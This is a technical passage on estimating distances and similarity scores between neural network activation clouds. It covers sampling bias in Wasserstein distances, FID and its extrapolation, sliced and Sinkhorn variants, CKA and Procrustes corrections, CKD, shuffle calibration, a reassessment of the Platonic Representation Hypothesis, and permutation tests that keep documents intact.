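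However, the bound is a poor explanation of these generalisation gaps. It covers a fixed network and a sample that was not used to train it. Under the paper's assumptions, the sample loss is then an average of n independent bounded numbers, and its error shrinks like n^(−1/2) whatever the dimension. The Wasserstein bound gives a weaker guarantee than this standard result. Neither result applies to the training loss used in the experiments, because the network has already fitted those examples. The correlation between dimension and generalisation may well be real, but it needs another explanation.

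Lowering the dimension does not reliably improve generalisation either. When Yu and colleagues narrowed one layer of a six-layer network from 100 neurons to 10, its intrinsic dimension fell, but their upper bound on the network's sensitivity to changes in its input rose. The generalisation gap did not consistently shrink.

### The Gaussian form and its bias

Replacing each cloud with a Gaussian, as FID does, avoids the n^(−1/d) rate. The distance then depends only on means and covariances, which are averages over the sample. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, work out the remaining bias by treating FID as a smooth function G of such averages. Let I be the true average and I + ξ the average of N samples, where ξ has mean zero and variance C/N. Then

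G(I + ξ) ≈ G(I) + ξG′(I) + ½ξ²G″(I).

The middle term averages to zero, but the last averages to ½G″(I)C/N. The expected FID is therefore the true value plus K/N, where K depends on the distribution that produced the samples.

For standard normal data, we can estimate K directly. When N is much larger than d, the squared distance between the Gaussians fitted to two samples averages about d²/(2N). With d = 768 and N = 50,000, this is about 6, so the distance is about 2.4, compared with about 36 for W₂ on the raw points. Data that vary equally in only 50 of the 768 directions have a bias in squared distance about 230 times smaller. Two layers, or two kinds of text, can therefore have very different biases at the same sample size.

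This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has a true FID of 10 and K = 20,000, while model B has a true FID of 9.5 and K = 50,000. With 50,000 images each, A scores 10.4 and B scores 10.5, so A looks better even though B has the lower true FID. Chong and Forsyth found that the ranking of two independently trained image generators with the same architecture changed with N. The common practice of using the same N for both models does not solve the problem.

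They propose extrapolating to an infinite sample:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their activations.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes at equal intervals from 5,000 to 50,000, and compute the FID of a random subset of each size.
3. Fit a straight line to FID as a function of 1/N.
4. Take the value of the line at 1/N = 0.

For model B in the example, the FID is 14.5 with 10,000 images and 10.5 with 50,000. A line through these values, plotted against 1/N, reaches the true value of 9.5 at 1/N = 0. Spacing the subset sizes evenly in N works better than spacing them evenly in 1/N, which would put most of the subsets at small sizes, where FID is noisier.

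Nobody can observe the FID of an infinite sample, so Chong and Forsyth tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000. The predictions were accurate for all the generators they tried. They also reduced the scatter by feeding the generators evenly spaced inputs instead of independent random ones, which cut the standard deviation of FID from 0.058 to 0.044 for one generator. A researcher with a fixed collection of prompts cannot space the inputs this way but can still fit the line.

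The main limitation for activation geometry is that the 1/N rule applies to large samples. With fewer inputs than neurons, the sample covariance matrix has no variance in some directions, and there is no reason to expect a straight line when the distance is plotted against 1/N. Five hundred prompts are far too few for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

The same extrapolation is much less promising for the Wasserstein distance itself. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 images cuts 1/N by 90%. If the error instead shrinks like N^(−1/20), the same increase only reduces that factor from 0.65 to 0.58, and the researcher would have to extrapolate from 0.58 to zero with an uncertain exponent.

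### Slicing

The sliced Wasserstein distance compares one-dimensional projections, so under mild assumptions its sampling error does not grow with the dimension and usually shrinks as n^(−1/2). In the normal example, every projection of either sample is a sample from a one-dimensional standard normal, and the floor with 1,000 points is about 0.08.

The signal shrinks too, since a shift of length s appears as only s/√d. How much slicing helps therefore depends on the kind of difference. Here are the true distances for three changes to the standard normal distribution, with the floors for comparison:

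| Change to the second distribution | W₂ | Sliced W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of length 10 | 10 | 0.36 |
| All activations halved | 13.9 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of one neuron doubled | 1 | 0.003 |
| Sampling floor, 1,000 points per sample | 37 | 0.08 |

All three distances are below the floor for the ordinary Wasserstein distance. With slicing, the first two are several times larger than the sliced floor, but the third nearly vanishes because a random direction puts very little weight on any one neuron. Multiplying the sliced distances by √d would not make any of them easier to detect, because it would raise the floor by the same factor.

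### The Monge Inception Distance

*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces FID with the Monge Inception Distance (MIND), which is 3d times the squared sliced 2-Wasserstein distance between the Inception-V3 activations of equal numbers of real and generated images. A pure shift of length s gives a MIND of 3s² and an FID of s², so the two are not interchangeable. Berthet and colleagues chose the factor of 3 because it brought MIND close to FID in the later stages of training an image generator.

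The recommended sample size for MIND is 5,000 images, compared with the usual 50,000 for FID. Between 100 and 1,000 directions are enough, but 10 are clearly too few. With 5,000 images, MIND uses less than a hundredth of FID's computing time and less than a tenth of its memory, not counting the time to generate the images.

One of the paper's tests measures how often sampling noise hides a real difference. It draws two samples of real images and one of generated images, and counts an error whenever the two real samples are at least as far apart as a real and a generated one. MIND reliably separated real from generated samples with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. This is a clear advantage, but it does not by itself establish the tenfold reduction in sample size that the paper claims. That claim rests mainly on how closely MIND with 5,000 images tracks FID with 50,000 during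 training.

The other tests checked whether a measure could put several versions of the images in the right order, with 512 trials at each sample size. MIND ranked five stages of a generator's training about as well as two simpler measures, a sliced version of FID and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between the two samples. With 5,000 or more images, MIND and MMD were equally good at ranking levels of blur, levels of added rectangles and proportions of unrelated face photographs, and FID was worse.

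So these experiments are better evidence against FID than for transport distances. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, 2024) also describes MMD as sample-efficient and unbiased, and reports that the Fréchet distance behind FID is neither. But MMD has drawbacks, because it requires choosing a scale and computing similarities between all pairs of images.

MIND was harder to deceive than FID or MMD. Berthet and colleagues took 4,096 copies of one image and altered them imperceptibly so that the mean and covariance of their activations approached those of real images. FID fell to 11% of its original value and MMD to 12%, but MIND fell only to 31%. Slicing therefore retains some information about the shape of the cloud that the Gaussian form discards. All these results come from images in a single network, and they do not show how many prompts a language model's activations would need.

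### Regularising with Sinkhorn

The Sinkhorn approach adds a penalty of strength ε that spreads each point's mass over several points in the other sample. Weed and Bach suggested that these distances might converge faster in high dimensions. For a fixed ε they converge at a rate of n^(−1/2), but the constant grows rapidly as ε shrinks, because a weak penalty leaves the original problem almost unchanged.

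The usual correction subtracts half of each sample's transport cost to itself. When ε is small, this does not remove the sampling floor, because every point can stay where it is and the subtracted terms are close to zero. In the normal example, the corrected squared distance would still be about 1,365.

Berthet and colleagues found it better to split each sample into two independent parts and subtract half the cost between them. That cost includes the sampling floor, so the floors cancel on average when the two distributions are the same. The split doubles the number of samples required. Before this doubling, the Sinkhorn version needed fewer samples than FID, but still a number of the same order.

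Cancelling the floor can also cancel real differences. Suppose one distribution is the 768-dimensional standard normal and the other is the same with all activations halved, so the true squared distance is 192. With 1,000 points in each part and a negligible ε, the cost between the two distributions is about 875. The costs within them are about 1,365 and 341, and half their sum is 853. The corrected value is about 21, a ninth of the true value. A shift of length 10 would come out at about 100, which is correct. In 768 dimensions, the best matching of 1,000 points is little better than a random one, so the corrected cost reflects little beyond the difference in means, as it does when ε is very large. A split-sample correction therefore detects shifts well, but a result near zero does not show that two clouds have the same geometry.

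### Smoothing the clouds or reducing their dimension

Another remedy is to blur both distributions with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ before comparing them. Blurring doesn't change the distance between a distribution and a shifted copy of it, but it removes detail much finer than σ. The covering argument suggests that it is then enough to estimate the mass in each cell of width σ, and with m cells the error is roughly proportional to √(m/n). This gives an n^(−1/2) rate in any dimension, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. If σ is half the width of the cloud in each of 20 directions, there are still about a million cells, so the better rate is little help with 1,000 inputs.

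Smoothing turns a sample into a mixture of n Gaussians, and comparing two smoothed samples takes many noise draws per point. Adding only one random vector to each activation would give a noisier sample, and with σ = 1 it would raise the floor in the normal example from 37 to 52.

A simpler approach is to project both clouds onto k fixed directions, such as the leading principal components, and compute the Wasserstein distance there. The convergence rate then depends on k instead of d, although with k = 10 it still takes about a thousand times as much data to halve the error. Projection never increases the distance between points, so the true distance in the subspace is a lower bound on the true distance in the full space. However, any difference outside the subspace is lost, and the leading principal components can omit a low-variance feature that matters to later layers.

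Projection works best when theory or earlier data suggests which direction to use. Projecting onto a single direction chosen in advance, such as the weight vector of a linear probe scaled to length 1, gives a floor of about 0.08 in the normal example. A shift of 10 along that direction appears as 10, compared with 0.36 after averaging over random slices. The direction has to come from separate data, because directions chosen to best separate the two samples will show a difference even when the distributions are identical.

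### Sampling error in the Gromov-Wasserstein distance

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares distances within each cloud, so it matters less if a point has no close partner in the other cloud. If a plan moves x to y and x′ to y′, the distance between x and x′ differs from the distance between y and y′ by at most the total distance the two points moved. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between two samples in the same space, defined with the factor of ½, is therefore never larger than the Wasserstein distance between them. The n^(−1/d) upper bound applies to it as well.

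The actual floor can be far lower. In the 768-dimensional normal example, almost all pairs of points in a sample are about 39 units apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. Even a random matching between the two samples therefore gives a Gromov-Wasserstein distance of about 0.7 for p = 2, and the best matching can only lower it. This distance looks very stable compared with the Wasserstein floor of 37.

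But we may learn little about the geometry from the low floor. Suppose that each neuron in the second sample takes only the values −1 and 1, with equal probability. The points then sit at the corners of a cube, and the true Wasserstein distance from the normal distribution is about 17.6. Yet their pairwise distances are again close to 39, with an even smaller spread, and a random matching gives a Gromov-Wasserstein distance of about 0.6. The Gromov-Wasserstein values in both cases are upper limits, so the best matchings might still distinguish the two, but finding those matchings is what makes this distance hard to compute. A small Gromov-Wasserstein distance between high-dimensional clouds is therefore weak evidence that their geometry agrees, unless clearly different clouds of the same size and dimension give larger values.

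## Whether scores on shared inputs escape the dimensionality problem

In their usual form, scores that compare two networks on the same inputs, such as CKA and Procrustes distance, do not escape the dimensionality problem. The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate in a wide layer because most points have no close partner in the other sample. Shared inputs give each point a known partner, but with a thousand inputs, both CKA and Procrustes distance can still make unrelated layers look similar, and the effect grows with the number of neurons. Unlike the Wasserstein floor, much of this error comes from a few identifiable terms that a researcher can remove.

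### Why unrelated layers can have a high CKA

Suppose two layers have d neurons each, and every activation is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The layers have nothing in common, so their similarity should be zero. Linear CKA compares their Gram matrices K and L, whose entries are inner products between inputs. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one input's activation vector, which is about d. The off-diagonal entries average zero and have a typical size of √d. Ignoring the small effect of centring, the sums in the CKA formula are

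Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ≈ nd² and Σ Kᵢⱼ² ≈ Σ Lᵢⱼ² ≈ nd² + n²d.

The off-diagonal products in the first sum cancel on average, but the n diagonal products are all positive because every input resembles itself in both layers. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ nd²/(nd² + n²d) = d/(n + d).

With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers therefore score about 0.80. With 100,000 inputs, they score 0.04.

The same effect compresses the scores of related layers into a narrow range. If the off-diagonal entries of K and L have correlation r, CKA is about (d + rn)/(d + n). With 4,096 neurons (d) and 1,000 inputs (n), correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 give scores of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.90. A researcher could easily read all three as strong agreement.

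Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the chance level. If both layers have participation ratio γ, the same calculation gives a chance level of about γ/(n + γ), which depends on the participation ratio rather than the width. The DINOv2 family's average participation ratio is 99 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on EuroSAT. At those ratios, the chance level for two unrelated layers and 1,000 images would be 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on EuroSAT. Raw CKA can therefore differ between two collections of inputs just because the chance level differs.

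Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.01 for any number of neurons. Researchers can also use the same k for every model, whereas the architecture determines the number of neurons. But the score's meaning still depends on the number of inputs, since the ten nearest of 100,000 inputs are usually much closer than the ten nearest of 1,000.

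### Removing self-pairs of inputs

The diagonal terms cause the high chance level, so the obvious correction is to leave them out. Song and colleagues published an estimator in 2012 that does this. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of ones. The estimator replaces each sum in CKA with

S(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

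The last two terms in the square brackets centre the data. Centring normally subtracts a mean that includes the input itself, which would bring some self-pairs back, so the formula averages only over sets of distinct inputs.

For the independent normal layers, the corrected CKA averages zero, with a standard deviation of about √2/n, or 0.0014 with 1,000 inputs. The correction removes an error of 0.80 and leaves little scatter, even though the layers have four times as many neurons as there are inputs. Individual corrected scores can be slightly negative because they vary around zero.

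### Removing self-pairs of neurons

Brain recordings add another bias because electrodes pick up only some of a region's neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that correcting only for the limited sample of inputs then makes CKA too low.

To see why, scale every neuron to have variance 1. Each sum in the denominator of CKA involves a single network, and it amounts to an average squared covariance over pairs of its neurons. For two different neurons this average is 1/γ, where γ is the participation ratio of the full population. A neuron paired with itself contributes 1. If the recording contains Q neurons, the average over all pairs is

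(1/γ)(1 + (γ − 1)/Q),

which is too large. The numerator pairs neurons from different networks and has no such excess, so

average score ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)).

If two populations each have a participation ratio of 300 and their true CKA is 1, sampling 200 neurons from each gives a score of about 0.40. The bias grows with the participation ratio, so a region with a high-dimensional code looks less similar to everything it is compared with than a region with a low-dimensional code does.

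The error multiplies the true CKA, so it is zero when the true CKA is zero, and a test on random data cannot reveal it. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) found that the input-corrected score is zero for random matrices regardless of the number of neurons, and concluded that the score was no longer sensitive to that number. Chun and colleagues point out that this conclusion holds only for unrelated representations.

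Their own estimator also leaves out the terms that pair a neuron with itself. They tested it on recordings from three visual areas in two monkeys by comparing two disjoint sets of electrodes from the same area in the same animal, for which the true CKA is 1 on average. The uncorrected and input-corrected scores were far too low and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator came close to 1 even with very few. Between the two animals, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for V1 (the earliest of the three areas), 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT (the latest).

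A researcher might hope to use the formula to predict the bias instead of removing it, but that requires the participation ratio, whose plug-in estimate is also too low. With only Q recorded neurons, the earlier rule for that estimate gains a term:

1/estimate ≈ 1/n + 1/Q + 1/γ.

With 200 inputs and 200 neurons, a population with a participation ratio of 300 appears to have a ratio of 75. The formula would then predict a score of 0.73 for perfectly aligned populations, and a researcher who observed 0.40 would wrongly infer a true CKA of about 0.55. The corrected estimator of the participation ratio avoids this error.

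### Which population the score describes

A researcher can usually record every neuron in an artificial network. If the goal is to compare two particular layers, counting pairs of a neuron with itself is therefore not an error, because only the inputs are a sample. It is an error if the layers stand for a larger population of possible neurons, such as those of a much wider network, because the neurons are then a sample too.

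The two questions can have opposite answers. Xiong and colleagues consider the same kind of independent normal activations as above, but treat the neurons as the sample. In both populations an input resembles only itself, so the two sets of similarities are identical and the true CKA is 1. The uncorrected score is still d/(n + d). A score of 0.80 is therefore too low as an estimate of the similarity between the populations, but far too high as a measure of the similarity between the two layers, whose activations are independent.

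To test stability across inputs in a given layer, it makes sense to correct for inputs only. Correcting for neurons too can make the score meaningless. For example, in the simulated layer of 256 independent neurons that scored zero on feature-split stability, different neurons have no covariance, so leaving out each neuron's pairing with itself would make the denominator of CKA zero on average.

The neuron correction is more useful when inputs and neurons swap roles. Chun and colleagues compare two categories of images in one brain area by computing a table of similarities between neurons for each category, then taking the CKA of the two tables. This requires the same neurons but not paired inputs, so unlike ordinary CKA, it can compare disjoint samples of inputs in one layer. The correction then accounts for sampling only some of the inputs. Without it, two samples of 100 inputs from the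 same distribution, with a participation ratio of 50, would score about 0.67 instead of 1.

A low CKA between categories suggests that a brain area represents them differently. Without the full correction for this bias, V1 already appeared to separate object categories, but with it, the scores in V1 were close to 1 for every pair of categories. The method has a limit similar to that of the Gaussian transport distance. It uses only products of two neurons' responses, so it cannot distinguish clouds that differ only in finer structure, such as clusters.

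### Why CKA still has some bias

Even with both corrections, CKA is generally still biased because it is a ratio of unbiased estimates with a square root in the denominator. Chun and colleagues find that this remaining bias is much smaller than the bias from sampling few neurons. It shrinks roughly as 1/N when the three sums are averaged over N independent measurements before taking the ratio.

Xiong and colleagues prove that nobody can remove it entirely. Suppose every neuron in network 1 has response pattern A. In network 2, a fraction p of the population has pattern A and the rest have an unrelated pattern B of the same strength. The true CKA is

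p/√(p² + (1 − p)²).

A researcher who records N neurons from network 2 learns about p only from the number that have pattern A. That number follows a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimate based on it is a polynomial in p. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no estimate of it can be unbiased over a range of values of p. The squared Procrustes distance in this example is 2 − 2√p, which is not a polynomial either.

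### How hard Procrustes distance is to estimate

Procrustes distance has a larger bias than CKA. The squared distance depends on the total variance of the two layers, which is easy to estimate, and on the sum of the singular values of their cross-covariance matrix, which is harder to estimate because singular values cannot be negative. If two layers are unrelated, the true cross-covariances are all zero, but each of the d² sample values is off by about 1/√n. These errors produce d positive singular values, which add up instead of cancelling. Geometrically, a rotation in d dimensions has enough freedom to fit accidental patterns in the sample and bring unrelated point clouds closer together.

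The following chance levels are for independent normal layers with 4,096 neurons each:

| Score | 1,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the Procrustes angle | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Linear CKA | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Linear CKA without self-pairs of inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 10) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* proves bounds on the error of the usual plug-in estimate of the squared Procrustes distance divided by the number of neurons, d. With n inputs, the error is with high probability at most d/√n, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The paper also constructs a case in which the error is approximately 1.70 × √(d/n), for activations of size at most 1 and n much larger than d. Doubling the number of neurons may therefore require two to four times as many inputs to keep the same accuracy.

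Halving the error in these scores takes four times as many inputs at any width, whereas halving it for the Wasserstein distance takes about a million times as many at an intrinsic dimension of 20. The constructed case is a worst case only for the plug-in estimate. Other estimators may do better, and errors may be smaller when a few directions contain most of the variance.

The paper's alternative estimator approximates the sum of the singular values without computing them directly. It combines unbiased estimates of the sums of their squares, fourth powers and higher even powers. This amounts to approximating a square root with a polynomial, which is difficult near zero, where the square root rises steeply. Adding terms to the polynomial reduces the bias but requires higher powers, whose estimates have more variance. The researcher can set a limit on the bias, and the method then minimizes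 the worst-case total error within that limit.

In recordings from mouse visual cortex with 40 neurons and 400 images, the alternative gave the right answer when the true similarity was 0, while the plug-in estimate was too high. When the true similarity was 1, the plug-in estimate was better. In that case the alternative's confidence intervals covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so removing the bias does not guarantee a useful estimate.

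### The centered kernel distance

Xiong and colleagues reach a much more optimistic result for the centered kernel distance (CKD). For each pair of inputs, let k be their similarity in network 1 and h their similarity in network 2, both centred and averaged over neurons. Then

CKD² = average of (k − h)² = average of k² + average of h² − 2 × average of kh.

These are the three quantities that make up CKA, but CKD adds and subtracts them instead of taking a ratio. In the example with patterns A and B, CKD² is 2(1 − p)². This is a polynomial in p, so the argument against an unbiased estimate does not apply.

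The estimator works as follows. Four inputs and two neurons from each network are enough to compute a very noisy estimate of CKD² that is correct on average. The estimator is the average of this calculation over every possible choice of distinct inputs and neurons. An algebraic shortcut makes the cost grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. If n is the number of inputs, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons and ε = 1/n + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, the variance is less than

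C(CKD² · ε + ε²).

The dimension of the input space does not appear outside the constant C. The estimate becomes more precise as the two representations become more similar, because the CKD² term shrinks.

This theorem and the Procrustes bounds can both be true because they involve different dimensions. In the Procrustes bounds, d is the number of neurons, and a larger d makes the problem harder because there is a larger rotation to fit. In the CKD bound, neurons are samples, so having more of them helps. That bound does not depend on the dimension of the inputs, such as the number of ways in which natural images can vary. The quantities also differ, since Procrustes distance depends on singular values and CKD² on averages of products.

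Input dimension does not affect the rate because the estimator only averages a quantity over random inputs, which does not require predicting how the network responds to inputs outside the sample. Similarly, an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people answer, not on how many characteristics describe them. Estimating a neuron's response to every possible image would require a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension.

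### What the constant hides

The proof gives C = 2¹⁶ × max(q, q²), where q is an upper bound on the fourth power of a neuron's deviation from its mean, averaged over neurons. If all activations lie between 0 and 1, q is at most 1, and CKD² cannot exceed 1/8. With q = 1, 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons per network, the bound allows a standard deviation of about 0.77, about six times the largest possible value of CKD². Even for identical representations, guaranteeing a standard deviation of 0.01 would take about 77,000 inputs and 77,000 neurons per network.

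So the theorem shows how the error shrinks but gives no guarantee at ordinary sample sizes. Xiong and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant and expect the best one to be considerably smaller. They recommend estimating the actual error by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the distance on many random resamples of both inputs and neurons. The bootstrap is unreliable when CKD is at or near zero, which is the result one hopes for in a stability test. For that case, they suggest a permutation test or a different kind of bootstrap.

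Dimensionality also affects the size of the distance itself. If every neuron has variance 1, CKD² is at most 1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the two representations. This limit is 0.04 when both ratios are 50 and 0.002 when both are 1,000. An error of 0.01 in CKD² would be tolerable in the first case but five times the largest possible value in the second. A bound on the absolute error therefore does not show that the relative error stays the same as dimensionality increases.

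The simulations do not fully settle this. Xiong and colleagues compared random one-layer networks with input dimensions of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that the variance divided by CKD² fell as the dimension rose, provided the samples were large. They take this to mean the estimates became more accurate. But CKD² also fell, and the squared relative error is the variance divided by the square of CKD², so the relative error could have risen even though the reported ratio fell.

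In tests on trained image networks and recordings from monkey brains, the error stopped falling when only the number of inputs or only the number of neurons increased, as predicted. The most efficient way to reduce the error is to increase both while keeping their numbers about equal. The pattern was similar for two image collections and three brain areas, but nobody measured the dimension of those inputs, so this is only indirect evidence about dimension. When every neuron in both layers is recorded, the neurons are not a sample, so only the number of inputs matters.

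The proof does not cover CKA, whose variance depended on sample size in very different ways in different experiments. With small samples, CKD was also better than CKA at ranking the similarities among four image networks and six brain recordings. An accurate CKA score requires good estimates of both the representations' agreement and each one's overall scale, so errors in the scale estimates affect the score. But CKD changes if all the activations in one network double, a difference many researchers would consider irrelevant. Xiong and colleagues do not present CKD as a better measure in general.

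Shared inputs therefore remove the exponential part of the dimensionality problem. The bias in CKA and Procrustes distance still grows with the dimension, but slowly enough that larger samples can realistically offset it. For CKA, a correction removes most of the bias without requiring more data.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Each correction so far applies to one score. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any of them:

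1. Compute the score s between two layers on n shared inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that inputs no longer correspond, and recompute the score. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort the 201 scores, including the original, and let τ be the 191st, which is roughly the 95th percentile.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling destroys the relation between the clouds but leaves each cloud unchanged. If the clouds were already unrelated, the original score is distributed like the shuffled scores, so it exceeds τ at most 5% of the time. A perfect score of 1 remains 1.

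For CKA, this closely matches the input correction. In the earlier example, the raw score was about (d + rn)/(d + n) and the chance level was d/(n + d). If we take τ to be the chance level, the calibrated score is r. Gröger and colleagues confirm in experiments that the calibration matches existing corrections. Shuffling also works for scores without a known correction formula, such as RSA and Procrustes distance.

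Shuffling cannot detect the bias from sampling too few neurons, because that bias disappears when the true similarity is zero, as it is after shuffling. Xiong and colleagues make a similar criticism of corrections that only find an empirical zero point. Shuffling's guarantee also requires that any input could equally well have been paired with any other. If a dataset contains five paraphrases of each question, ordinary shuffling breaks up these groups, so the researcher has to use restricted permutations that preserve them.

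Gröger and colleagues call the effect of the number of neurons the width confounder. They also describe a depth confounder, which arises when a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and reports the highest score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs of layers, and the maximum of 768 chance scores is higher than their average. A researcher can correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all the layers of one model, recomputing the maximum for each shuffle, and comparing the original maximum with those from the shuffles. Calibrating each pair before taking the maximum does not correct for it.

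In a simulation of unrelated models with eight times as many neurons as inputs, the highest raw CKA rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. The rise must have been tiny, because with 1,024 inputs the chance scores vary so little that the maximum over all pairs of layers should exceed their average of 0.89 by only about 0.001. The number of layers probably matters more in real models because their layers differ in participation ratio, and the maximum tends to come from the pairs with the highest chance level.

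### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that, as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge to a shared model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Part of their evidence was that vision and language models become more similar as they grow. Larger models are also wider and deeper, so the similarity expected by chance may rise too.

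Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 pairs of images and captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The number of neurons ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. If the neurons were independent and the two layers equally wide, the chance level of CKA would range from 0.16 to 0.89. For each score, they measured the correlation between similarity to the vision models and the language models' ranking by performance:

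| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After calibration, CKA and other scores that depend on the whole point cloud no longer rose systematically with model size, but neighbour overlap still did. A comparison of video and language models showed the same pattern, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the two largest video models.

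This is good evidence that chance similarity produced much of the apparent global convergence. It is weaker evidence against any global convergence, since correlations of about 0.4 remain and the lack of a clear trend does not prove there is none. Calibration could lower neighbour overlap only slightly, because its chance level was about 0.01, so the confounders cannot easily explain its trend.

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Their evidence about distances is that CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which gives weight only to short distances, showed no alignment after calibration. That test may not be very sensitive, because most inputs in a wide layer are about equally far apart, and a narrow kernel can then make every input similar only to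 itself. The raw and shuffled scores would both be close to 1, making a real relation hard to detect. The evidence for shared neighbours is stronger, but the experiment defines "local" as the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs, so the result may reflect agreement about broad topics as much as about fine distinctions between similar images.

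## Separating sampling noise from real dependence on the inputs

More data and better estimators bring a score closer to its population value, but that value depends on the distribution from which the researcher samples inputs. Suppose two networks each have a single neuron, with activation max(0, x) in the first and |x| in the second, where x is the input. On inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two neurons have identical activations, so linear CKA is 1. On inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, linear CKA is 0.2, even with unlimited data. Both scores are correct, because the activations are equal on positive inputs but differ on negative ones.

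A single network's geometry can also differ between input sets. In network 1, the negative inputs all produce an activation of 0 and form a single point, while the positive inputs form a line. When two samples differ in geometry, a researcher therefore needs to know how much of the difference would disappear with more data.

### Splits, cross-set comparisons and permutations

Take two sets of inputs, such as news articles and computer programs, and a distance between activation clouds. Four steps separate sampling noise from a real difference:

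1. Split each set at random into two groups of n documents and compute the distance between the groups. Average over many splits. This gives a sampling floor for each set.
2. Compute the distance between n documents from one set and n from the other. The excess is this distance minus the average of the two floors.
3. Pool the 2n documents from step 2, shuffle the set labels and recompute the distance. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of distances, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.
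4. Repeat the first three steps at several values of n.

The following numbers are invented. They are squared 2-Wasserstein distances in one layer, for a researcher with 4,000 documents of each kind.

| Documents per group (n) | News and news | Code and code | News and code | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 420 | 300 | 410 | 50 |
| 500 | 400 | 286 | 395 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 381 | 273 | 380 | 53 |
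| 2,000 | 363 | 259 | 365 | 54 |

The floors fall slowly as n grows, but the excess does not shrink, so the difference between news and code is probably real. Detecting it requires both floors. With 1,000 documents, news and code are slightly closer together than two samples of news, because the news cloud is more spread out than the code cloud and has a higher floor. Using only the news floor would therefore have shown no difference.

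For step 3, suppose that 999 shuffles with n = 1,000 give distances between 336 and 348. The original distance of 380 is larger than all of them, so the p-value is 1/1,000. The test works because, if both sets came from the same distribution, every assignment of labels to documents would be equally likely. The shuffle that calibrates CKA is different, since it breaks the pairing of inputs between two networks. The shuffled distances should not be used to measure the excess, because each shuffled group is about half news and half code, which puts these distances well below the floor for news alone.

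An excess of 53 shows that the clouds differ, but the true squared distance could be much larger, because subtracting the floors can remove most of a real difference. This happened in the earlier example with normally distributed activations that were halved.

Every comparison has to use the same sample size. In the table, two news samples are 420 apart with 250 documents each and 363 apart with 2,000 each. Changing the sample size alone therefore shifts the distance by 57, which is more than the excess between news and code. If a researcher has 2,000 articles but only 500 programs, splitting the programs leaves 250 in each group, so all three distances should use 250 documents per group.

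The procedure also works for paired scores. To test whether the CKA between two models differs between two image collections, a researcher can compare the difference in scores with the differences between random halves of each collection, and then shuffle the collection labels of whole images. Step 4 can overturn the result because the chance level of uncorrected CKA differs between collections. For two unrelated models with DINOv2's participation ratios, 200 images from each collection would give scores of about 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on EuroSAT, and this difference would probably be significant in the permutation test. With 10,000 images from each, the scores would be about 0.010 and 0.002.

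### Why whole documents have to stay together

With one activation vector per token, 100 documents of 1,000 tokens give 100,000 points. These points are not independent, because tokens in the same document share a topic, an author and much of their context. If a researcher splits the tokens at random into two groups, nearly every document contributes to both. The groups then resemble each other much more than two samples drawn from separate documents would, so comparing them underestimates the sampling noise.

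Shuffling individual tokens also invalidates the permutation test. Suppose an activation has variance 1, of which 10% comes from differences between documents and the rest varies independently from token to token. If we draw two sets of 100 documents from the same source, each containing 100,000 tokens, the difference between their average activations has a standard deviation of about 0.045. Shuffling tokens would give an estimate of about 0.0045, which is ten times too small. A test at the 5% level would then find a difference about 85% of the time, even though the sets come from the same source. Each set's 100,000 tokens estimate the average only about as precisely as 990 independent tokens would.

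The solution is to keep each document whole when splitting and shuffling the data. The same applies to groups of related inputs, such as paraphrases of one question, frames of one video, or copies of one news agency story on several websites, so all members of a group should go into the same half.

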